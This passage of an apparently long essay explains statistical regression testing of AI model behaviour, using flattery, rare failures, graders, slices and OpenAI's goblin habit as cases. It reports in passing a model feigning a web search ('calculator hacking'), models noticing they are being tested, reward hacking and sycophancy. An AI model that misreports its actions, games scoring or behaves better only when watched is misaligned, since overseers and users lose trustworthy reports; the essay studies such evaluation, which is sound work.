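The loss is easy to calculate. Suppose a team picks m prompts at random and runs each of them k times. Every prompt has its own failure rate, and the variance of these rates is the between-prompt variance. The result of a single run also varies by chance, and this is the within-prompt variance. Averaging k runs of one prompt divides the within-prompt variance by k but leaves the prompt's own rate as it was. Averaging over m prompts then divides everything by m:

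variance of the measured rate = between-prompt variance / m + within-prompt variance / (mk)

The first term stays the same however large k becomes. For example, a model that fails half the time on one prompt in ten and never on the others has an overall failure rate of 5%, a between-prompt variance of 0.0225 and a within-prompt variance of 0.025. If the team has a budget of 1,000 runs and uses 1,000 prompts once each, the standard deviation of its measured rate is about 0.7 percentage points. It rises to 1.6 points with 100 prompts run ten times each, and to 4.8 points, almost as large as the rate itself, with ten prompts run 100 times each.

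The ten-prompt test can also miss the failure entirely, because there is a 35% chance that none of the ten prompts is a bad one. The team would then see 1,000 clean runs and conclude from the 3/n rule that the failure rate was below 0.3%, when it is really 5%. A team with only ten prompts should use n = 10, which gives a bound of 30%, too loose to be of much use.

Real prompts can differ even more than this. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of their harmful requests in 25 ways each without changing the meaning. For one request, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that Phi-4 would answer the original wording harmfully less than once in a million tries. For the worst of the 25 rewordings, the estimate was 19%. A regression test that used only the original wording would almost never have failed.

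Repetition does help detect change on a fixed set of prompts, because the differences between the prompts stay the same. The tracker LiveNerf, for example, asks Opus 5.5 the same 78 questions every day. If it asks each question once, chance alone can give a day's score a standard deviation of up to 5.7 points, and the difference between two days' scores a standard deviation of up to 8 points. In the worst case, a one-day drop would have to be about 16 points to stand out. Comparing weekly averages lowers this to about 6 points, so LiveNerf could detect a moderate decline within a couple of weeks, but only on those 78 questions.

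### Stopping early and leaving a result undecided

Running every test thousands of times is expensive, and some of those runs are unnecessary. If a new version fails 15 of its first 20 runs, the team doesn't need the other 2,280. But the team can't apply the usual 5% test after every batch and stop at the first alarm, because each check adds another chance of a false alarm. Five evenly spaced checks raise the overall chance of one from 5% to about 14%.

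Sequential tests solve this with stopping rules that account for the repeated looks. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) applies one of these, Wald's sequential probability ratio test, to AI agents. The team chooses an acceptable pass rate and an unacceptable one, say 90% and 80%. After each run, it divides the probability of the results so far at an 80% pass rate by their probability at 90%. A failure doubles this ratio because it is twice as likely at 80%, and a pass multiplies it by 8/9. For a 5% chance of rejecting a good version and a 10% chance of accepting a bad one, the team rejects the version when the ratio reaches 18 and accepts it when the ratio falls to about 0.105.

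With these numbers, five failures in a row are enough to reject a version, and 20 passes in a row are enough to accept it. The test averages about 54 runs if the true pass rate is 90% or 80%, compared with roughly 100 for a fixed-length test with the same error rates. A version with a pass rate between the two takes longest, about 80 runs on average, and some tests can run well past 100. Rare failures still take many runs to test for. If the test has to distinguish a 1% failure rate from a 2% one with the same error rates, accepting a version takes at least 222 runs, even if every run passes.

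AgentAssay also adds a third verdict, inconclusive, to the usual pass and fail. The software runs a scenario several times and calculates a 95% confidence interval for the pass rate. The verdict is a pass if the whole interval is at or above the required rate, a fail if the whole interval is below it, and inconclusive otherwise. Suppose the team requires 85% and the agent passes 90% of its runs. After 50 runs the interval is about 79% to 96%, so the verdict is inconclusive. It is still inconclusive after 100 runs. After 200 runs the lower end just reaches 85%, and the agent passes.

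The third verdict is useful because people can easily mistake a small test that finds no significant difference for proof that nothing has changed. When Bhardwaj compares two versions, a result without a significant drop passes only if the test had enough runs to detect a drop of the size the team cares about. A result fails only if the drop is both statistically significant and large enough to matter.

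Bhardwaj tried the system on five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in three scenarios: online shopping, customer support and writing code. The 7,605 runs cost $227. He reports that sequential testing cut the number of runs by 78%. This is a bigger saving than in the example above, but the saving varies with how far the agent is from the borderline and how many runs the fixed test would have used.

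He also reports that "behavioral fingerprints", which summarize features such as the tools an agent used and the length of its reasoning, detected changes 86% of the time in cases where counting passes and failures detected none. Fingerprints are a good way to notice that an agent's behavior has changed, but someone would still have to check whether it has become worse.

The experiments cost about three cents a run. Bhardwaj estimates that a complex task on a leading model would cost $5 to $15 a run, so each check of 50 scenarios with 100 runs each would cost $25,000 to $75,000. A 78% saving would reduce that to $5,500 to $16,500. He proposes to save more by analyzing recorded runs, which requires no new model calls and works for several kinds of test. But recordings of the old version can't show how often a new model fails. Each AgentAssay scenario also has a single input, so a pass applies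 only to that input, however many times the agent ran it.

### Behaviors too rare to sample

Some behaviors matter even if they occur in only 1 in 100,000 runs. By the 3/n rule, a team would need 300,000 clean runs to show that a behavior was rarer than that. If a model handles a million requests a day and does something terrible in one in a million, it will do so once a day on average, with about a 63% chance of at least one case on any given day.

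A large developer can do a lot with direct sampling. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI takes real conversations with an earlier model, removes identifying details, and has the new model write the next answer. Graders then count how often each of 20 kinds of misbehavior appears. After GPT-5.4's release, the team repeated the count on real traffic and compared it with the pre-release forecast.

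Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. For harassment, the forecast was 36.5 cases per 100,000 answers and the real rate was 63.4. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and found 35.2, a factor of 21. Most of that error came from differences between the simulation and the live service, so a larger sample would not have corrected it.

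Overall, the simulation worked about as well as assuming that every rate would stay the same as in the previous model, but it was better where something had changed. In 13 cases, the rate of some prohibited content had changed by at least half, and the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them. OpenAI also has a collection of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, which is close to a suite of incident tests. Results on these prompts indicated the correct direction in seven of the 13 cases, about as many as guessing would.

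Williams and colleagues calculated that a sample of 700,000 answers would reliably reveal a new kind of misbehavior only if it appeared in at least 0.003% of answers, or about 1 in 35,000. They assumed that they would notice a new behavior only after ten cases, because a single odd answer would not look like a pattern. The 3/n rule would give a much lower figure, but it applies to a behavior that the team is already looking for. A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in the sample.

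For rarer behaviors, researchers have to extrapolate. A prompt that has never produced a bad answer may still have some probability of producing one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate this probability for each of, say, 1,000 prompts. On a suitable logarithmic scale, the highest probability in a set of prompts rises about as much from 100 prompts to 1,000 as from 1,000 to 10,000, so they fit a straight line through the ten highest estimates and extend it to 100,000 prompts.

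The main experiments concerned requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. Across all settings, 72% of the forecasts for the worst prompt were within a factor of ten of the true value. The share was 86% when 900 prompts were used to forecast for 90,000. The average error was still 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so the misses must have been very large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, which is more dangerous than being too high.

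To save computing time, Jones and colleagues mostly calculated the probability of one particular harmful answer, although a model could give the same information in many other words. They never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, and they assumed that future users would send the same kinds of prompts as the ones in the test. That assumption fails if an attacker adapts to the model or a new product attracts different users.

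Angell and colleagues use a method called importance sampling, which can count any harmful answer. They alter the model's internal activity to make a version that misbehaves often, and collect answers from that version. They weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to write it compared with the altered one. If the altered version is 1,000 times as likely to produce an answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a case. The method can estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers, and it matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It also worked for flattery in a small test with 20 leading questions. It requires access to the model's weights, which the developer has but outsiders usually don't.

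The method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) needs only the model's answers. Eshra and colleagues studied answers that run on far too long or repeat themselves endlessly. Their method finds the prompts with the longest answers in a first sample, searches similar prompts for even longer answers, and repeats the process. If each round keeps the top tenth, five rounds reach an event with a probability of 1 in 100,000. As few as 200 answers were enough for an estimate, and the method worked on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But it needs a behavior that comes in degrees, because each round ranks prompts by how close their answers come to the event. The prompts are also token strings generated by a mathematical procedure, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading their figures as rates among real users.

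Estimates of this kind are hard to check. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes new ways of scoring them for probabilities from 1 in 100,000 down to 1 in a billion, which are too low to measure by ordinary sampling. It also finds that a common simplifying assumption about a model's internal activity tends to make the estimates too high. For now, a developer can use such methods to decide which rare behaviors deserve attention first, but they are too uncertain to show that a model has met a strict limit.

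### Choosing the tolerated rate

No test of a model's answers can confirm that a bad incident will never happen again. After a million clean runs, the failure rate could still be 3 in a million, which would mean 30 failures a day for a service with 10 million conversations a day. If a developer needs a guarantee, it has to come from the software around the model, such as a sandbox that blocks access to the user's home directory.

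For everything else, somebody has to choose a limit above zero. Statistics can show how much testing a limit requires, but not how much flattery is acceptable. Huo and colleagues observe that agent developers already use acceptable failure thresholds, which they judge project by project with no agreed standard. AgentAssay likewise leaves the required pass rate to its users.

The engineer who writes the test probably shouldn't set the acceptable failure rate alone, because the choice depends on how many people the failure will affect and how badly it will hurt them. Unwanted flattery in 1 of 10,000 conversations may be tolerable, but deleting someone's files at the same rate is not. Someone who answers for harm to users and has the authority to delay a release should therefore set the limit. Even that person works for the company, which pays for the testing and the delay, while users bear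 most of the harm. Publishing the limit would at least let outsiders object to it. Williams and colleagues make a similar suggestion about their forecasts, which they think developers should publish together with the rates they later find.

Before anyone sees the results, the same person has to decide how often the team may reject a good version, how often it may accept a bad one, and what to do if a test is still undecided on release day. The developers also have to aim well below the limit. If the limit is 1% and passing requires 300 runs without a failure, a version needs a failure rate of about 0.07% to have an 80% chance of passing.

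## From one bad transcript to a class of behavior

Before counting failures, a team has to decide what qualifies as one and which prompts to test. These decisions were obvious for SQLite's ticket 1433, but they are hard for a chatbot that flatters people.

In an invented example, a woman tells a chatbot that she resigned this morning. She is putting her $60,000 savings and a loan against her house into a friend's restaurant. She hasn't seen the restaurant's accounts, but she has a good feeling about it. The model replies that this is a brave and inspiring decision and that she should trust her instincts. She later reports the conversation, and the developer agrees that the model should at least have mentioned the risk to her house. Someone then has to write an incident test.

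### Three tests from one transcript

The quickest test is to replay her exact message. An oracle that is a fixed rule might fail any answer containing "trust your instincts". That rule would miss an answer that called her plan visionary and wrongly fail one that told her to read the accounts before she trusted her instincts. A person or a good grader would judge both answers correctly, but the test would still cover only one message. A new version of the model could pass by warning her about the restaurant and still praise the next user for selling his house to buy cryptocurrency.

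Another problem with replaying a long conversation is that the new model has to continue from replies it might never have written. Suppose the old model had praised her plan only in its tenth reply. If the nine replies before it were already gushing, the new model may keep up the tone and fail the test because of a situation it would not have got into by itself. Sending only her messages doesn't solve this, because the later ones respond to the old replies.

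A second test uses paraphrases, say 50 rewordings of her message. This is an improvement, because Angell and colleagues' rewordings of harmful requests showed how much wording can matter. The test still misses every reckless decision that doesn't involve a restaurant. It can also flag good answers when a paraphrase leaves out important facts. "I'm investing in a friend's restaurant" omits the loan, the resignation and the unseen accounts, so a friendly reply to it may be reasonable. Someone should check each paraphrase against a list of the facts that made the original decision reckless.

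The third test covers a broad class, unwarranted approval, which could mean approving of something more strongly than the facts in the conversation justify. It would include supporting a man's decision to stop taking his heart medication because he feels fine, or telling a student that a weak essay is ready to submit. Even this definition leaves unclear whether the model is approving if it helps the woman write the resignation letter without praising or warning her.

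The broad test is also the most likely to flag warranted praise. A woman who has just paid off $30,000 of debt deserves congratulations. A nurse who leaves her job to join a restaurant after studying its accounts and setting aside a year's living costs probably does too. If the oracle only detects enthusiasm, it will fail good answers to both, and a fix that stops the model from praising anyone will get a perfect score. The test therefore needs contrast cases in which praise is warranted, and the team should separately count how often the model withholds it.

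### The oracle problem

In testing, the oracle problem arises when the expected output is unknown, ambiguous or impractical to determine, according to Zheng and colleagues. The problem is severe for chatbots because many different answers can be acceptable. A good reply to the woman could set out the risks, ask one pointed question about the accounts, or urge her to see a lawyer before she signs anything, so the developer can't save one of these replies and require later versions to match it.

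One way around the problem is to pick cases where the right behavior is obvious. In CheckList, a method Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues proposed in 2020, testers list the abilities a language program should have and write a small group of simple cases for each. For unwarranted approval, the list might include noticing that a user could lose her home, noticing that she lacks essential information, and praising her when she has earned it. Most people would agree on the right response in simple cases of each. But a model may handle those cases well and still flatter users whose plans are only somewhat foolish, where flattery is probably hardest to spot.

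### Comparing answers to related inputs

Metamorphic testing can reveal errors without anyone having to decide whether any single answer is right. The tester changes an input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output, and checks whether it does. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, a program that labels film reviews as positive, neutral or negative should give "The movie is good" and "The movie is excellent" the same label. If the labels differ, at least one is wrong. The expected connection between the outputs is called a metamorphic relation.

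The restaurant message suggests several relations. If the woman says the plan is her sister's, the model's assessment should stay the same. If she adds that the restaurant has failed two health inspections, the assessment should not become more favorable. If she adds that an accountant has checked the books and that she has a year's expenses in reserve, it may reasonably become more favorable. The sister version is especially useful because flattery is aimed at the person asking, so a flattering model will probably rate the plan lower when it belongs to someone else.

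Satisfying a relation is necessary for good behavior but doesn't prove it. A model that praises every plan equally, whoever it belongs to, would satisfy the sister relation. With a chatbot, the team also has to compare many answers to each version of the message, and it still needs a person or a grader to judge how approving each answer is. A grader that is somewhat too strict does less harm here because it will usually be too strict with both versions.

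*Alteron* (Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad, 2026) turns metamorphic relations into a regression test for text classifiers. The tool makes a fixed set of pairs, each with an original text and an altered copy. Some alterations are superficial, such as extra spaces, typos or changed capitals, and others affect the meaning, such as an added negation. The tool runs the old and new versions of the classifier on every pair but keeps only the pairs whose original text both versions classify correctly, so that a general change in accuracy doesn't distort the comparison. It then compares how often the two versions satisfy each relation and can block a release if the rate has fallen too far.

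The tool was tested on four versions of a BERT-type classifier, an older and smaller kind of language model that sorts texts but can't hold a conversation. The updates between versions were retraining, distillation (training a smaller model to imitate a larger one) and quantization (storing the model's numbers less precisely). In 81 comparisons, the tool found 16 regressions and classified 11 as serious enough to block a release. In one case, retraining raised accuracy from 46% to 73%, but the share of pairs in which extra spaces made no difference fell from 69% to 45%, a regression that an accuracy score alone would have missed.

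All 16 regressions came from superficial alterations, and none came from task-specific relations such as adding a negation. The experiment is good evidence that rising accuracy can hide new weaknesses. It provides little evidence about how well relations based on meaning would work, and a test for flattery would mostly need relations of that kind.

### What a grader's mistakes do to the count

Most teams will need a grader to check a broad class of free-text answers. Two numbers describe the grader's mistakes: sensitivity, the share of bad answers it flags, and specificity, the share of acceptable answers it does not flag.

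Suppose 1% of a model's answers contain unwarranted approval, and a grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97%. Of 10,000 answers, 100 are bad, and the grader flags 90 of them. It also flags 3% of the 9,900 acceptable answers, which is 297. Only 90 of the 387 flags, about 23%, are correct. The developer would see a failure rate of about 3.9%, almost four times the real one, and many of the false alarms might well be warranted praise.

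| Answers that are really bad | Answers flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.1% | 3% |
| 1% | 3.9% | 23% |
| 2% | 4.7% | 38% |
| 20% | 20.4% | 88% |

The same grader is therefore much more useful on prompts that often provoke flattery than on ordinary traffic, where flattery is rare. However, the failure rate on provocative prompts doesn't measure how often the model flatters real users.

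False alarms also make regressions harder to detect. When the true rate doubles from 1% to 2%, the flagged rate rises only from 3.87% to 4.74%. To detect that doubling, a team needs about 8,500 runs per version with this grader, compared with about 2,300 with a perfect one.

A team can correct the average if it knows how often the grader is wrong:

true rate = (flagged rate − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

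The corrected failure rate here is (0.0387 − 0.03) / 0.87, or 1%. But the correction is sensitive to small errors in the specificity. If the specificity is really 96% instead of 97%, the same flagged rate gives a negative failure rate, which is impossible. To measure a specificity of about 97% to within one percentage point, people would have to identify around 1,100 acceptable answers and count how many the grader flags.

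They would have to do some of this again for each new version. Suppose a new version flatters no more than the old one but writes more warmly, and the grader mistakes some of the warmth for flattery. If the grader's specificity falls from 97% to 96%, the flagged rate rises to 4.86%, a bigger increase than a real doubling of flattery would cause.

The simplest remedy is for people to read the flagged answers. In the example, they would read 387 answers instead of 10,000 and find 90 of the 100 bad ones. To reduce the reading further, a second model could grade the flagged answers first. If its mistakes were independent of the first grader's, it would cut the 297 false alarms to about nine while keeping 81 of the 90 correct flags. But two language models may wrongly flag the same warm but justified answer, so the second would probably remove fewer false alarms than this.

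### Slices between one case and an average

Once a team has graded answers to hundreds of prompts, it has to decide what to compare between versions. In *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023) proposed comparing scores on slices, which are groups of related cases, because they considered a single case too small a unit and an overall average too large. A version would fail if its score on any slice fell by more than a set amount.

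They tested five OpenAI models released between March 2022 and September 2023, using four different prompts to have each model decide whether comments were toxic, and treated every pair of models as a possible update. On average, an update turned 10.9% of the individual answers from right to wrong. At that rate, about 22 tests in a suite of 200 single-case tests would fail at every update, even when the update was an improvement overall. In 63.8% of these regressions, the model had given the same answer in all 20 repeated runs, so most were not borderline cases.

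The mistakes were also unevenly distributed, which an average would hide. Of the discussions from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, 42.5% were toxic, but these accounted for 90% of the regressions. Ma and colleagues also found that regressions were more common when the toxicity was severe, political or directed at code. With only 74 toxic discussions in the set, those differences are suggestive at best.

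Testing slices separately can also catch a regression with fewer runs. Suppose the class of unwarranted approval has 20 equally large slices, such as money, medication and schoolwork, and the model flatters people 5% of the time in each. A new version raises the rate to 25% for money only. The overall average rises from 5% to just 6%, which takes about 8,200 runs per version to detect. Testing the slices separately takes about 90 runs of each, or 1,800 in total, even with a stricter threshold to keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. But if flattery increased slightly in every slice, the average would show it sooner than any one slice would, so it makes sense to keep both tests.

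Ma and colleagues could form slices because earlier researchers had labeled the GitHub discussions by hand. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) looks for slices automatically in tests of an agent that repairs software. It first runs the old version of the agent on 500 real programming problems and calculates ten measurements from the logs of each run. These include how much of the run the agent spent testing its repair, how often it edited the same file, and whether it changed the same files as the accepted human repair.

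An evolutionary search then sorts the 500 problems into slices. It starts with many random ways of dividing them, combines and alters these, and keeps the best over thousands of rounds. In a good division, the agent nearly always succeeded or nearly always failed within each slice, and the measurements are similar within slices and different between them. The resulting slices have five to 19 problems each.

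Muse and colleagues examined four changes to the agent, two of the underlying model and two of the prompt.

| Change | Problems solved before | Problems solved after | Slices that became worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral Small 2 to Kimi K2 Thinking | 56.4% | 63.4% | 13 of 52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.4% | 76.8% | 7 of 52 |
| First change of prompt | 56.4% | 50.6% | 28 of 52 |
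| Second change of prompt | 37.8% | 62.4% | 12 of 60 |

Three of the four changes improved the overall score, but all three made some slices worse. However, Muse and colleagues count any increase in failures as worse, so one new failure is enough in a slice of five problems. They also build the slices from the old version's successes and failures, so a slice in which the old version solved every problem can only stay the same or get worse. If such a slice has five problems, each with a 5% chance of failing on a rerun, it has a 23% chance of seeming to regress even if the agent hasn't changed. Rerunning the old version would show how many of the regressions in the table could be due to chance.

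CASPER is also meant to reduce testing. It runs one to four problems from each slice on the new version and predicts which slices have become worse, so developers can examine those first. Its order was better than a random order for all four changes, by 8% to 49% on the paper's measure of how quickly the regressed slices are found. The improvement was generally larger with more problems per slice, but running four problems from each of the 52 slices already uses 208 of the 500 problems.

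The method doesn't transfer directly to flattery. Its measurements describe how an agent repairs code, and Muse and colleagues say that each new field needs its own measurements. A chatbot developer would probably do better to start with slices that people can name, such as money or medication, and split any slice whose failures turn out to be very different from one another.

### Generated scenarios

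A class with 20 slices requires hundreds of prompts, and one bad transcript supplies only one. Developers can have a language model write the rest. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced a tool in which an AI agent converses with the model under test and looks for many kinds of bad behavior. The first trial tested 14 models with 111 starting instructions. Petri is for exploring, so once developers know which behavior to look for, a second Anthropic tool, Bloom, is closer to what they need for an incident test.

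*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal et al., 2025) describes a process that starts from a written description of a behavior and, optionally, example transcripts, which could include the restaurant conversation. A language model analyzes what the description covers and writes scenarios intended to provoke the behavior. It then simulates the user and any tools in conversations with the model under test. A grader scores each conversation from 1 to 10, and the main result is the share that score 7 or more.

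To check whether the results were meaningful, the researchers secretly instructed Claude models to behave in ten odd ways, one at a time, and compared each with the same model without the instruction, using 50 conversations per test. Bloom clearly separated the two in nine of the ten cases. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model did about as often. Flattery was among the nine, although Bloom's written summary also reported significant flattery in the ordinary model, particularly toward users who seemed vulnerable or wanted honest feedback. These results are encouraging for detecting large differences, such as those produced by an instruction to behave oddly, but 50 conversations would not reveal a rise from 1% to 2%.

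Gupta and colleagues also scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of several graders. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest, with a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 would mean it ranked the transcripts in exactly the same order. This agreement doesn't show that the grader rarely flags acceptable transcripts, and 40 transcripts are too few to show that. Even if all 40 had been acceptable and the grader had flagged none, its false-alarm rate could still be about 7%. The researchers had refined the grader's instructions by studying mistakes made by Claude models, which may have given Opus an advantage.

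Bloom normally writes new scenarios each time it runs, even from the same description. For a regression test, the developer should save one set of scenarios and use it on both versions of the model. Otherwise, a difference between the sets could be mistaken for a difference between the models. Bloom can repeat prompts exactly, but only for conversations with a single user message.

Generated conversations may also look artificial, and a model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual. Gupta and colleagues saw newer Claude models remark fairly often that they were probably being tested. Replaying a real user's message should reduce this problem. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and new measures to make the conversations more realistic. Anthropic has since built Bloom into Petri and handed development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit. It has also released an add-on that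 can test a model with its real system prompt and surrounding software.

It is unclear how much a test's realism affects its results. In tests for reward hacking, where a model games the scoring instead of doing the task, researchers in an Anthropic program gave the testing agent real system prompts, tools and code. Its tests then won a comparison for realism 32.8% of the time, up from 4.6%, but the measured rate of reward hacking didn't change significantly.

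### Who chooses the class

A skeptic could object that the author of a class-level test decides the result by choosing its prompts. Suppose a model flatters 20% of people who announce reckless decisions and 1% of people who share everyday news. If the test contains equal numbers of both, the failure rate is 10.5%. If nine-tenths of the prompts are everyday news, it is 2.9%. With a limit of 5%, the same model fails the first test and passes the second, even if both were written in good faith.

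Leaving the choice to a language model doesn't remove this problem. When Gupta and colleagues had different models write questions to test for political bias, GPT-5's were largely neutral, while Grok 4's leaned toward the Democrats more than any other model's. Results also depend on which model plays the user. One of the ten odd behaviors was growing more cheerful during a conversation. The altered and ordinary models differed by about one point on the ten-point scale when GPT-5 played the user, and by about six points when other models did.

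The objection is strongest against a single failure rate that a company presents as a fact about its model. It is weaker against a comparison of two versions on the same mixture of prompts, though the choice of mixture still determines which regressions the team can see. Reporting each slice separately also helps, because readers can then apply their own weights.

To check the definition, several readers who don't know which version wrote each answer can independently apply it to the same set. The team should measure agreement on the answers that at least one reader marked as bad, because overall agreement is misleading when failures are rare. Two readers who each mark five of 100 answers as flattery will agree on 90 of them even if they never mark the same one. If readers often disagree about certain cases, such as people who quit their jobs with six months' savings, the developer should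 clarify the definition or exclude those cases and say so.

Held-out variants check whether the repair works beyond the prompts the engineers wrote. If flattery has fallen to 1% on those prompts but is still 8% on the variants, the repair was too narrow. Someone other than the engineers should write the variants, preferably with a different model, because variants from the same source are likely to miss the same cases.

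Neither check can show that the class includes everything it should. Readers may agree on every case in a test even if nobody thought to include cases about medication. Later complaints are the best evidence of such gaps. If users keep reporting flattery that falls outside the definition, the developer should widen the definition and rerun the old version on the new set, since a rate from the old set would no longer be comparable.

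## Finding the cause in training and repairing it

Once a test shows that a new version of a model flatters people more often than the old one, the team has to find the cause and repair it. In SQLite, the repair is usually a few corrected lines of code, which later versions inherit. When a behavior comes from training, there may be no single place to correct it, and the next model may not be built from the corrected model.

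### Searching a code history and a training run

Programmers can use bisection to find the change that broke a test. They run the test on the version halfway between one that passed and a later one that failed, which rules out half the changes, and repeat this with the remaining half until one change is left. Ten runs are enough to search 1,000 changes. Bisection works well because the old versions are all available, building one takes minutes, and each version differs from the previous one by one small change.

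Two releases of a language model may differ in the pretrained model, the example answers, several reward signals and the proportions of each, and all of these affect the same billions of numbers. Developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the model at various points in training, and can bisect these to find when a behavior appeared. Each checkpoint may need hundreds of runs, because the test has to measure a failure rate. But if ten reward signals were in use at that point, the developer can't tell from the checkpoints which one was responsible. To find out, they would have to retrain from an earlier checkpoint once for each signal, leaving that signal out. Anthropic could ablate Claude Code's system prompt line by line because each attempt required only an evaluation, whereas each attempt here requires a training run.

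Training a model again doesn't produce the same model. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong et al., 2020) describes two image classifiers with the same design and training data that started from different random numbers. Both labeled 78.3% of the test images correctly, but they differed on 10.4% of the images. If a developer removes a reward signal, trains again and finds less flattery, some of the drop may be due to chance. Training several copies with and without the signal would show how much, but it would take several times as much compute.

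### OpenAI's search for the goblins

The fullest public account of such a search is OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked the model's answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked the team to include those words. Use of "goblin" had risen 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" 52%. The model used them in metaphors, such as calling a software bug a gremlin. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

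The rise was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time the team checked which responses mentioned goblins. ChatGPT users could choose among several personalities, and one of them, Nerdy, produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". An average Nerdy response had about 78 times as many mentions as an average response elsewhere (66.7/2.5 divided by 33.3/97.5).

This correlation was strong, but it did not show that training was the cause. The Nerdy system prompt told the model to be playful with language, which might by itself lead it to mention goblins, and people who chose Nerdy may have asked about fantasy games more often than other users. OpenAI thought the pattern did rule out a general internet trend, because that would have spread the goblins more evenly.

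The team then used Codex to compare answers from reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same task that did not, and looked at how the reward signals had scored each group. The signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the answers with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets. Users' interests can't explain this difference, since both groups of answers responded to the same tasks. Training with a signal with this bias would be expected to produce more goblins.

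The comparison doesn't show whether the signal favored the word itself or a playful style that often came with it. OpenAI could have tested this by replacing "goblin" with "nuisance" in each answer and scoring it again. The 76.2% is a share of datasets, so it doesn't measure how large the advantage was.

The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but goblins also appeared in answers without the prompt. OpenAI tracked answers with and without it during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same relative proportion in both. It concluded that the habit had probably transferred from answers with the prompt to answers without it. This is plausible because the same model weights produce both, but anything else in the training run that encouraged mentions of creatures could also have raised both rates.

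OpenAI also described a feedback loop. Developers often use a model's answers as examples in later training. If the reward makes goblins more common, some of those examples will contain goblins, and a model that learns to imitate them will produce more. The team searched GPT-5.5's example answers and found many with "goblin" and "gremlin". Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons also appeared as tics, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate. The loop could therefore have operated, but the search can't show how many of GPT-5.5's goblins came from it.

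In mid-March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. This intervention on an existing model is better evidence than a correlation, but it shows only that offering the personality had increased how often users saw them. To show that the Nerdy reward had caused the habit during training, OpenAI would have needed an ablation comparing two training runs from the same checkpoint, one with the reward and one without. It reports no such experiment, which is understandable for a habit that did little harm.

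*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) has stronger evidence about the cause of a different behavior. OLMo 2, an open model that outside researchers can study along with its post-training data, was more likely to comply with a harmful request when the prompt also contained a distraction. The researchers traced this to particular preference data, which are pairs of answers labeled to show which one is better, and tested changes to those data. Removing the examples they had identified reduced the harmful behavior by 63%, swapping the labels reduced it by 78%, and removing the contributions of problematic source models reduced it by 85%. None of these repairs eliminated the behavior, but because the researchers changed the suspected cause and measured the effect, they could be much more confident than OpenAI that they had found the cause.

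### The next model was already in training

After finding the cause, OpenAI removed the reward signal that favored goblins and filtered training data containing creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the investigation ended. When employees tried it in Codex, they noticed the goblins immediately. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but it still mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

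Large models take so long to train that work on the next may begin while people are still investigating the last, which could hardly happen with SQLite. Developers then have to repair both the model in use and the training process for its successors, and the repair may come too late for a model already in training. OpenAI's account gives no figures for a model trained entirely after the repair, so readers can't tell from it whether removing the reward and filtering the data were enough.

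OpenAI therefore added an instruction to the Codex prompt for GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that it forbids mentioning goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* explains that the instruction became public because OpenAI had posted the prompt on GitHub with the rest of the program.

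### Comparing the repairs

OpenAI used several kinds of repair to fix the goblin problem, and developers have others. They differ in how quickly they work and in how well they carry over to the next model.

| Repair | Speed | Reach | Possible side effects | Does the next model inherit it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return to the old version | Hours or days | Everyone using the withdrawn version | Users lose the update's improvements | No, unless the developer also removes the cause from training |
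| Add an instruction to the system prompt | Hours or days | Only products that use that prompt | The model may avoid legitimate uses of what the instruction forbids | Only if someone keeps the instruction |
| Filter the training data | After a new training run | Every product that uses the new model | The filter may remove useful examples | Yes, if the developer also filters new data |
| Change the reward signal | After a new training run | Every product that uses the new model | The model may lose what the signal was meant to encourage | Yes, unless the habit returns through old training data |
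| Train the current model further | Hours to weeks | Every product that uses the repaired model | Related good behavior may suffer | Only if the next model starts from the repaired one or gets the same training |

A rollback is the quickest way to undo a bad update completely, and OpenAI used one for the flattering version of GPT-4o. It would have been a poor choice for the goblin metaphors, which had been growing more common since GPT-5.1. To fix that minor problem, OpenAI would have had to go back several versions and give up a great deal of ability.

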